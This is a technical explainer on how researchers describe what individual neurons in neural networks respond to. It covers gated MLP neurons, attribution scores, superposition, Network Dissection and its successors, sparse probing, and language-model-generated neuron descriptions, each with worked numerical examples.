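# Describing what individual neurons do across many concepts

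## What a neuron computes and why one score does not describe it

An artificial neural network consists of neurons, simple units that each take in many numbers and output one, called the activation. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports 239,616 neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Training sets each neuron's weights, and nobody decides in advance what any one neuron will respond to.

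Interpretability is the study of what the parts of a trained network do. Researchers traditionally hoped to give each neuron a short label, such as "curves in an image" or "names of cities". Some neurons fit such a label, but many respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and neither a label nor a single importance score describes those neurons well. The alternative is to record a neuron's response to each of many concepts and to study separately how the neuron affects the model's output.

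### Neurons in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and a stack of layers updates it. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both parts add their output to the stream, so that after layer i

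r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a is the attention output and m the MLP output.

In the original design, the MLP has two weight matrices, and each neuron has an input vector in the first and an output vector in the second. The neuron's activation is the dot product of its input vector with the residual stream, passed through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The layer then multiplies each neuron's output vector by its activation and adds up the results. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a memory in which the input vector is a key and the output vector is the value stored under it. In the paper's 16-layer model, which has 4,096 neurons per layer, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons had a non-zero activation on a typical input. The output of a layer is therefore usually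 a sum of hundreds of scaled output vectors.

Newer models mostly use a gated MLP, which has three matrices. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared eight versions of the layer and got the best predictions from two gated ones, GEGLU and SwiGLU (a log-perplexity of 1.633 and 1.636, against 1.677 for ReLU; lower is better). He had no explanation for the gain and credited "divine benevolence". The model families PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen went on to adopt SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). The formula is

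MLP(x) = W_out ( σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_in x) )

where x is the normalised residual stream, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and σ is, in SwiGLU, the function Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). Swish looks much like ReLU but dips a little below zero for negative inputs. For a single neuron the formula comes to

h = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

and the neuron adds h × w_out to the residual stream.

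The gate vector w_gate mostly determines whether the neuron is active at all. The input vector w_in determines the size and sign of the activation, and w_out determines the direction in which the neuron pushes the stream. Suppose the gate product is 3 and the input product is 2. Swish(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is 5.7. If the input product is −2 instead, the activation is −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. If the gate product is −5, the activation is close to zero unless the input product is very large. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gate product only slightly below zero gives a small activation with the opposite sign to the input product. A gated neuron can therefore have one set of triggers for positive activations and another for negative ones,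 and anyone who looks only at the highest activations will miss the second set.

"Neuron" usually means one coordinate of the vector h. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses the word more broadly, for a single dimension of the output of any component, including attention heads.

### Concepts and concept profiles

Comparing a neuron with a concept requires putting both in the same form. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats each as a function on inputs. The neuron's function f(x) returns its activation, and the concept's function c(x) returns the probability that the input has a given property. Examples of concepts are "cat" and "this token belongs to a date". Human annotators label each input 0 or 1, while a second model can supply values in between.

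Researchers then record both f and c on a collection of inputs, called a probing dataset, and measure how strongly the two are associated. The simplest measure is the neuron's average activation on inputs that have the concept minus its average activation on inputs that don't. Repeating this for every neuron and concept fills a table with one row per neuron and one column per concept. Each row is a neuron's concept profile, and sorting a column shows which neurons respond most to that concept. For Gemma-2-2B and a thousand concepts, the table has about 240 million cells.

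Such a table covers only the concepts someone listed and the inputs in the dataset. A neuron whose row looks blank may respond to a concept that is missing from the list.

### What an attribution score loses

Much work on neurons condenses all this into one number. The simplest such attribution score is activation times gradient:

s = h × ∂m/∂h

Here m is a measure of the output, such as the probability of the right answer, and the gradient ∂m/∂h is the rate at which m changes as the activation changes. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) explains why the product makes sense. The direct way to measure what a neuron contributes is to ablate it, which means setting its activation to zero (or to its average over a dataset), running the rest of the network as usual, and seeing how m changes. If m changes roughly in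 a straight line as the activation goes from h down to 0, the total change is the slope times the distance, which is s. Ablating every neuron would take one run per neuron, and large models have millions, whereas a single backward pass yields all the gradients. The gradient method relies on the straight-line assumption, which refined methods such as integrated gradients relax.

Now take two neurons and let m be the logit of the correct token, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

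| Neuron | Activation | Gradient | Score | Change in m if the activation rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | +2 |

A and B have the same score, so ablating either should lower the logit by about one unit. But A is strongly active and the output is not very sensitive to it, while B is weakly active and the output is very sensitive to it. This difference matters for steering, which means raising or lowering an activation to change what the model does, because the same change in activation has four times the effect when made to B.

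Part of that difference can be a matter of units. Multiplying a gated neuron's w_in by four and dividing its w_out by four leaves the model's outputs exactly the same, but makes the activation four times as large and the gradient a quarter as large. The score also stays the same, which is a point in its favour. Raw activations are hard to compare between neurons because their units can differ in this way, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) includes a variant of its method that multiplies each activation by the length of the output vector. The objection to the score is clearer if A and B are the same neuron on two prompts, because the units are then the same. The first prompt contains a lot of whatever the neuron responds to, but the later layers make little use of it. On the second prompt, the reverse is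 true.

Averaging over inputs loses something else. Here are the scores of three neurons on four kinds of text:

| Neuron | City names | Dates | Program code | Surnames | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating C should hurt the model only on city names, while ablating D should hurt it a little on everything, yet C and D have the same mean score. E helps with one kind of text and hinders with another, so its mean is the same as that of a neuron that does nothing. The maximum is different for C and D, but it is the same for C and a neuron that scores 4 in every column. Any single number will give the same score to some neurons that behave differently.

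For each neuron, Yamamoto and colleagues took the highest score across the tokens of each question, summed these over thousands of questions about everyday life in 16 countries, and subtracted the same score on a control set with the question text removed. This picked out under 1% of all neurons, and suppressing them cut results on cultural benchmarks by up to 30%. A single score worked well for that purpose. To find neurons tied to one particular country, however, they had to give each neuron a profile of 16 separate scores, one per country, and then discard neurons that did not stand out for the country in question.

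### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron that responds to one coherent concept is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Geva and colleagues saw an early sign of this when they sampled 160 neurons and showed graduate students the 25 training passages that most strongly activated each one. The students found 3.6 recurring patterns per neuron on average. Some of those patterns may be related, so the figure is not a count of separate meanings.

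The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it. In a simple example, two neurons represent three features, and their activations can be negative, as in a gated MLP. Each feature has a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two: (1, 0) for city names, (−0.5, 0.87) for dates and (−0.5, −0.87) for code. A later layer detects a feature by taking the dot product of the two activations with that feature's direction and applying ReLU.

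| Present in the input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recovered (city, date, code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City name | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Date | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Code | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| City name and date | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it appears alone. The directions overlap, so a city name also produces a reading of −0.5 for dates and for code, but ReLU sets these negative readings to zero. When two features appear together, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three appear, they cancel completely. This effect is called interference, and how much it distorts the readings overall depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then only about 1% of the inputs with at least one feature have more than one. If each is present in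 half of inputs, the share is 57%. Neuron 1 responds to all three features and neuron 2 to two of them, even though the network is orderly.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the final ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions, at any sparsity, because they could not remove the interference. Elhage and colleagues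 cautioned that it was very unclear what to generalise from these toy networks to real ones.

The same layer can hold neurons of both kinds. In the example above, city names and dates could share neuron 1 with opposite signs, while neuron 2 responds only to code. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that real networks may do something similar, with dedicated neurons for the most important or frequent features and shared ones for the rest. Polysemantic neurons are also possible without superposition. If two neurons stored two features, each along a diagonal, both neurons would respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own neuron.

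### Why study neurons at all

Even if features are directions that need not line up with neurons, Elhage and colleagues give a reason to look at single neurons, which is that the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. For example, if two neurons have values (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result therefore depends on the neurons' own axes, which Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because we could rotate its contents, apply the opposite rotation to all the weights that take input from it, and have the same model in different coordinates.

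A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will. There is some evidence that the basis matters in practice. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for circuits (small sets of units that account for a behaviour) behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits made of MLP activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output, which has no privileged axes. With a better attribution method, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. The test used short template sentences, so it is a favourable case.

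The main rival to the neuron as a unit is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

where x is a vector of activations, f a much longer vector of learned features, and x̂ the attempt to rebuild x. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises having many active entries in f. In the example with three features and two neurons, the hope is that an SAE would find three entries, one each for cities, dates and code. SAEs for real models have many thousands; a public set for Llama 3.1 8B has about 32,000 per layer.

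Researchers dispute how well SAEs do this. Ye and colleagues found that an SAE's reconstruction of a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B captured 70% of the variance. On the same layer, classifiers that predicted properties of the text reached an accuracy of 0.846 using learned features and 0.827 using plain neurons. The same test on a transformer with random weights gave 0.798, which suggests that the test is not very demanding. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features while capturing about 71% of the variance. The case for moving from neurons to SAE features is thus weaker than the theory of superposition alone would suggest, and plain neurons remain a serious option.

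### Trigger, effect and importance

What activates a neuron, what it causes, and how much it matters are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Recording activations on a probing dataset addresses only the first. A neuron may respond reliably to dates and still have no visible effect on the output, because later layers don't use it or because other neurons supply the same information.

What activates a neuron also does not determine its effect. Gerstner and Schütze describe some neurons that detect a direction in the residual stream, such as the one for "review" as the next word, and add more of it. Others detect the same direction and subtract it. Two such neurons would have similar concept profiles but opposite effects. Showing a neuron's effect requires an intervention. For example, Arora and colleagues steered the neurons that link a city to its state and changed the model's answer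 to a question about the state's capital.

A neuron's importance depends on the task and on how importance is measured. Setting an activation to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so Arora and colleagues mainly replace activations with their average. A large effect also doesn't show what activates the neuron. Sajjad and colleagues note this limitation of attribution methods in general, which find the neurons that matter for a prediction but don't identify the concepts those neurons have learned. Yamamoto and colleagues faced this problem because their questions about culture all name a country, so a neuron could score highly simply by responding to the name. They wrote a second set of questions whose answer was always a country but could be found in a short passage without cultural knowledge, and removed from their list the neurons that scored highest on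 this set.

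## Matching neurons to a list of labelled concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced an automatic way to compare neurons with labelled concepts in images. Later methods changed the labels and the scoring, but most follow the same outline.

### Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues worked with convolutional networks, which process images. A unit in such a network applies one small filter at every position in its input, so its output for an image is a grid of activations, called an activation map. In most work on image models, "neuron" means one of these units. To label the units, the team merged several image collections into a probing dataset called Broden, which has 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and whole scenes. Broden labels most concepts pixel by pixel, and a pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the front leg of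 a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

The procedure for one unit has five steps:

1. Record the unit's activation map for every image.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. The marked pixels form the unit's mask.
4. Compare the mask with each concept by computing the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that belong to both divided by the number that belong to at least one of them.
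5. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided that this is above 0.04.

Suppose the dataset has a million pixels, so that the mask covers 5,000 of them, and the list has three concepts.

| Concept | Pixels with the concept | Of these, in the mask | In either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 8,000 | 2,600 | 10,400 | 0.25 |
| Bus | 4,000 | 1,200 | 7,800 | 0.15 |
| Road | 100,000 | 1,000 | 104,000 | 0.01 |

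The unit gets the label "car". "Bus" also passes the cut-off, but the last step discards it, so the label doesn't show that the unit responds to more than one kind of vehicle. IoU also depends on the concept's size. Even if all 5,000 pixels of the mask lay on roads, the IoU for "road" would be only 0.05, because the mask has a fixed size and roads take up much more space.

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If the mask and the concept are equally large, they need to share only about 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of labelled units but not how the networks rank.

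They summarised each network by the number of distinct concepts its units matched. The project's website also shows the share of units that matched any concept, for a 256-unit layer at two points in its network's training on scenes. The network seems to be AlexNet, an early image classifier. The share was 39% at one point (MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*) and 40% at the other (MIT CSAIL's *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*). Many of the matches are weak. The first of these pages lists six units for "tree", all with an IoU between 0.04 and 0.06, while the best "car" unit has 0.19.

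A larger list of concepts gave broadly similar results. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) scored the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of another scene classifier, VGG-16, against 1,825 concepts. It reports matches with 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, although the network had no object labels during training.

Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the labels. Raters saw the image patches that activated a unit most and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, people could make sense of 194 of the 256 units. For those units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the descriptions that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017)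 breaks the results down by type of concept. In the last layer, raters accepted 75% of the object labels but only 39% of the texture labels. Some disagreements were about which description to prefer. For one unit, the automatic label was "crosswalk", whereas a person had written "horizontal lines".

Bau and colleagues tested whether any direction in a layer would match some concept, given over a thousand to choose from. They applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones, and the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Lost information does not explain the drop, since in a related test Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers of a network on top of a rotated layer and it reached an accuracy of 51.7%, against 51.9% without the rotation. The drop therefore supports the view that training tends to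 line up concepts with individual units, at least in these networks.

### Combining concepts with logic

A single label leaves out whatever else a unit responds to. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) therefore searches for formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. In the example above, "car OR bus" covers 12,000 pixels, of which 3,800 are in the mask, so its IoU is 3,800 / 13,200 = 0.29, which is higher than the IoU for "car" alone.

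There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. They kept the ten best formulas found so far, extended each with further concepts, kept the ten best results, and repeated this up to a maximum length. On the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Part of this rise is automatic, since a search that allows longer formulas can still return the short ones.

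The formulas corrected some misleading labels. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula included pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, excluded football fields, and had an IoU of 0.17. The unit apparently detects sports grounds in general.

A formula with many ORs may describe one broad concept or several unrelated ones, and the IoU does not distinguish the two cases. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and 31% were polysemantic. Most of the meaningful units responded to groups of related things, such as towers or bathroom fittings. Ten responded to a narrower version of a listed concept, for example "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

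The same method works on text if the concepts are properties of sentences. Mu and Andreas applied it to a network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Their concepts included "this word occurs in the first sentence" and "the two sentences share more than half their words". One neuron fired when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and it pushed the network towards "contradiction". The better a formula fitted a neuron in this network, the less accurate the network was when the neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). For the image classifier, the correlation was +0.31. Mu and Andreas attribute the difference to the simplicity of their text concepts, because a neuron that a rule about words can summarise is probably relying on a shortcut. A good match is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is doing something useful.

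Beam search can miss the best formula because it drops combinations whose early steps score badly. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) offers a search that is certain to find the best one. Another limitation is that the mask covers only the highest activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide a unit's activations into several ranges and find a formula for each. A unit can then have one description for its strongest activations and another for its moderate ones.

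### Doing without pixel labels

Marking every object in thousands of images is slow, and only a few datasets have such labels. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) does without them by using CLIP, a model whose image and text encoders give similar vectors to an image and a fitting caption. The user supplies any set of images and a list of concepts in words, and CLIP scores every image against every concept. For each neuron, the method averages each image's activation map into one number, then chooses the concept whose scores across the images are most similar to these averages.

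Here is a small example with four images and two concepts:

| Image | Neuron's mean activation | CLIP score for "dog" | CLIP score for "beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

If we measure similarity by ordinary correlation, "dog" gets 0.99 and "beach" gets −0.38, so the neuron's label is "dog". *CLIP-Dissect* compares several similarity functions, and the choice of function can change the label.

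Adding a concept now takes only a word, but the averaging discards the location of the activation. If every leash in the images is attached to a dog, a neuron that detects leashes will look like one that detects dogs, whereas comparing pixels would tell them apart. Any mistakes CLIP makes also carry over to the labels.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses an open-vocabulary segmentation model to locate concepts within images without human annotation. The user writes one or more lists of concepts, such as bird species and body parts. Given only a concept's name, the model produces a mask of the pixels that show it. A beam search then looks for the best formula of up to three concepts for each of five activation ranges.

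On a dataset that also has human labels, the segmentation model's labels gave scores about as good as the human ones. For the highest activations, the mean IoU was 0.079, compared with 0.070 for the human labels. The descriptions differed more than the scores, as the two approaches shared only 56% of their labels in that range. Some differences were trivial ("CD player" versus "video player"), while others came from errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

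IoU scores are not comparable between activation ranges. With human labels, IoU averaged 0.219 in the lowest range and 0.070 in the highest, yet the lowest range often had the least informative descriptions. When a unit's weak activations don't align with any particular concept, the search tends to return a common one such as "building".

Users can set the level of detail by choosing which lists to use. For one unit in a network that classifies birds, La Rosa and Gilpin got a formula of species and colours from the first kind of list and a formula of body parts from the second. The formula from all the lists together had the highest IoU, but it had room for only three concepts, so it left out some that appeared in the formulas from the separate lists. A hundred people rated the descriptions for this network from 1 to 5. The new method scored 4.30 for relevance to the task, compared with 2.59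 for a version limited to the fixed vocabulary of an ordinary segmentation model. That version scored higher on whether the concepts appeared in the highlighted regions at all (3.83 against 3.32), probably because raters find it hard to fault a label like "bird".

### Sparse probing in language models

Text has no pixels, but each token or passage can have labels, such as "this is French" or "this person is an athlete". A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. In a sparse probe, the classifier may use only a few neurons. For a limit of k neurons, the prediction is

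p = s( b + Σ w_i h_i ), with the sum over a set of at most k neurons

where h_i is a neuron's activation, w_i and b are numbers that training sets, and s squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means choosing both the set of neurons and the weights. With k = 1 the probe finds the single best predictor, and raising k shows how many neurons it takes to predict the property well. An exact search soon becomes expensive, since a layer with 4,096 neurons already has more than eight million pairs.

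*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to language models. Its case studies covered facts from the Wikidata database, neurons that respond to the general context of a passage, and polysemantic neurons in early layers.

Unlike a comparison of one neuron with one concept, a sparse probe can find a property that several neurons represent together. Its choices need careful reading, though, as a case with two neurons shows:

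| Text | Neuron F | Neuron G | F − G |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Program code | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the three kinds of text are equally common, F alone identifies French with 67% accuracy, because it also responds to code. A probe that uses both neurons is always right, since it can subtract G from F. The probe includes G only to cancel F's response to code, so G's inclusion doesn't mean that G responds to French.

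### Saliency and selectivity

A neuron can respond strongly to a concept without being specialised in it. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, measure the two properties separately. They define saliency as the mutual information between a neuron's activations and a concept's labels, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Mutual information measures how much the activation reduces our uncertainty about whether the concept is present. It is high for any reliable association, including that of a neuron which is active except when the concept appears. Selectivity is the share of the neuron's total saliency that belongs to one concept:

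selectivity(i, j) = saliency(i, j) / Σ_c saliency(i, c)

where i is the neuron, j the concept, and the sum runs over every concept c on the list. The two can come apart in either direction:

| Neuron | Saliency for dates | For prices | For page numbers | For surnames | Selectivity for dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.33 |
| K | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neuron J carries a lot of information about dates but just as much about other numbers. Neuron K carries hardly any information about dates and none about the other concepts on the list. Looking only at saliency would favour J, and looking only at selectivity would favour K, even though K may be useless.

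Selectivity also depends on which concepts are on the list. If we delete prices and page numbers, J's selectivity for dates rises to 1, although the neuron has not changed. Knauer and colleagues saw the effect of list length when they studied TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, on records of emergency patients, with diagnosis codes as the concepts. Each "neuron" was one of the 192 numbers in a layer's output for the column to predict. Their lists had 24 broad diagnoses, 282 narrower ones and 354 narrower still. A neuron whose saliency is the same for every concept has a selectivity of 0.04 on the first list and 0.003 on the last, and the significant results fell into two separate groups, as we would expect. Less than 1% of the neurons were both significantly salient and significantly selective for some diagnosis.

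*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026), an earlier paper by two of the team, has a real case like J. Knauer and Rodner based saliency on how a neuron ranks among all the others for a given concept. One neuron ranked first of 2,304 for transport accidents, the highest possible saliency, but its selectivity was only 0.30, and the result was not statistically significant. Another ranked about fifth for congenital malformations and had a selectivity of 0.73, the highest they found. They concluded that they had not found a "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to one concept and little or nothing else.

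Both papers tried sparse probes as a comparison. In *ConceptTracer*, the probes missed the neurons with the highest selectivity. This is not very surprising, because a probe selects neurons that predict a label well, whether or not they also respond to other concepts. An exhaustive search that ranks neurons by saliency and selectivity was also bound to do best on those two measures.

### Confirming labels on new images

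The methods described so far score a label on the same data used to choose it. Concept Induction adds a test on new images. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) applies it to the 64 neurons in one of the last layers of a network that classifies images into ten types of scene. For each neuron, the team collected a positive set of images that produced at least 80% of the neuron's highest activation and a negative set that produced at most 20%. A program then searched a concept hierarchy derived from Wikipedia for a description that fits the positive images but not the negative ones. It scored each description by its coverage, the share of images across the two sets that the description classifies correctly.

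Next, the team searched Google Images for each label. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the images they tested activated the neuron, and this confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 neurons. For 29 of these, activations on a separate batch of images were significantly higher for the label than for other labels in a statistical test. In an earlier study with another dataset and network, the same group had confirmed labels for 19 neurons.

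The test on new images is a strength, but many of the confirmed neurons are not very specific. The one labelled "fence" was active for 99% of fence images and 78% of non-target images. The paper defines the second figure ambiguously, but if it refers to images of other concepts, the neuron responds to most images and only somewhat more often to fences. The neuron labelled "crosswalk" is much more specific, at 81% and 23%. Six neurons have the label "snowy mountain", which is also one of the ten types of scene that the network was trained to recognise, so the label may reflect the network's answer more than a distinct concept. Half of the neurons in this one layer have no confirmed label.

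Coverage is also hard to interpret by itself. With 20 positive and 600 negative images, a description that fits no image would have a coverage of 0.97, because it is right about every negative image. Most of the confirmed labels have a coverage between 0.94 and 1, but the paper does not give the sizes of the positive and negative sets.

### When several labels fit at once

Every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, so a neuron that responds to dogs will show some association with all three concepts. *HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) studied such hierarchies in image classifiers, using the relations between concepts in the lexical database WordNet. The method uses gradients to find which positions in a layer matter for a concept, then trains a classifier to separate those positions from the rest. A neuron's score for the concept is its Shapley value, an estimate of how much the classifier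 improves on average when the neuron is added to random groups of other neurons.

In the network VGG-19, neuron 445 contributed more than any other neuron to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributed to "canine". The training labels were only for specific categories such as "husky". Wang and colleagues conclude that the network learned the broader categories by itself.

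High scores at several levels do not show which level a neuron represents. Suppose that 40% of the mammals in a dataset are dogs and half of the animals are mammals. The table gives the average activation of two imaginary neurons:

| Concept | Neuron that responds only to dogs | Neuron that responds to all mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 |
| Cat | 0 | 1 |
| Mammal | 0.4 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.2 | 0.5 |

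Both neurons respond to dogs, mammals and animals. The row for cats separates them most clearly, so a list needs sister concepts as well as broader and narrower ones. The proportions in the dataset also matter, because if every mammal in it were a dog, nobody could tell the neurons apart. A list with several levels also lowers selectivity, since even the first neuron's total is split between "dog", "mammal" and "animal".

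Some shared neurons do not fit into a hierarchy. Wang and colleagues found neurons that contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the classifier for "bird" responded to the wheels of cars.

### Concepts that are missing from the list

A method that chooses from a list of concepts cannot report one that is missing from it, as Bau and colleagues acknowledged from the start. A unit that detects something absent from Broden gets a low score, even if its behaviour is clear to a person. That may be one reason people could interpret about three quarters of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, while only about two fifths scored above the cut-off on what seems to be the same network.

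A plausible substitute label, such as "bullring" for sports grounds, is worse than a low score, which at least warns the researcher. Formulas can help to reveal the problem. Mu and Andreas found a unit described as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks polysemantic. The images showed that the unit responds to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. A count of polysemantic neurons based on the formulas alone would have wrongly included it.

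A high score doesn't guarantee that a label is right either. La Rosa and Gilpin probed their bird classifier with images of everyday scenes because those images had human labels. Some units matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, far above the usual range, although the network's training images contained no pool tables. The list of concepts and the probe images were unrelated to what the network had learned.

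An open vocabulary makes such gaps easier to repair. One unit in the scene classifier had the description "trade name" and "brand". After looking at the images, La Rosa and Gilpin added "shop" and "shop window" to the list and ran the search again. The new description included both and had a higher IoU. A wrong guess would have done little harm, since the search ignores a concept that doesn't improve the match. But a person had to notice the problem and think of the right word, which is hard for thousands of neurons. The method also can't describe some visual patterns, because current segmentation models can't mark them reliably even when the user can name them.

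## Language models that write descriptions of neurons

A method that chooses a neuron's description from a list needs someone to write the list first. A language model can instead read some of the text that activates a neuron and write a description of the neuron, which may include a concept nobody thought to list. Most methods of this kind still follow a procedure that researchers at OpenAI published in 2023.

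### Explainer, simulator and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 had two roles. As the explainer, it wrote the descriptions. As the simulator, it predicted a neuron's activations from the description alone, which made it possible to score the description. The procedure for one neuron has four steps:

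1. Run the small model on a large collection of text and keep the passages where the neuron's activation is highest.
2. Give the explainer these passages as a list of tokens, each with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the simulator the description and some passages without their activations, and have it predict the activation at each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the description's score.

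The predictions need not be whole numbers. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, explain that the simulator assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 10, and that the prediction is the average weighted by these probabilities. If the simulator gives 50% to 8, 30% to 10 and 20% to 0, the prediction is 7. Here is how two descriptions of an imaginary neuron might fare on a short text:

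| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "days of the week" | Predicted from "changes of plan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| meeting | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| moved | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| to | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Friday | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| morning | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.95** | **−0.40** |

"Days of the week" gets a high score even though it misses most of the response to "morning".

The score also depends on which passages the simulator gets. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, point out that most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore combined random passages with passages containing the neuron's top activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that each score used five of each.

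OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Choi and colleagues note that the average score was 0.151. OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, while Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI said that most of these high-scoring neurons were not very interesting, and that people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because both the explainers and the procedure have improved.

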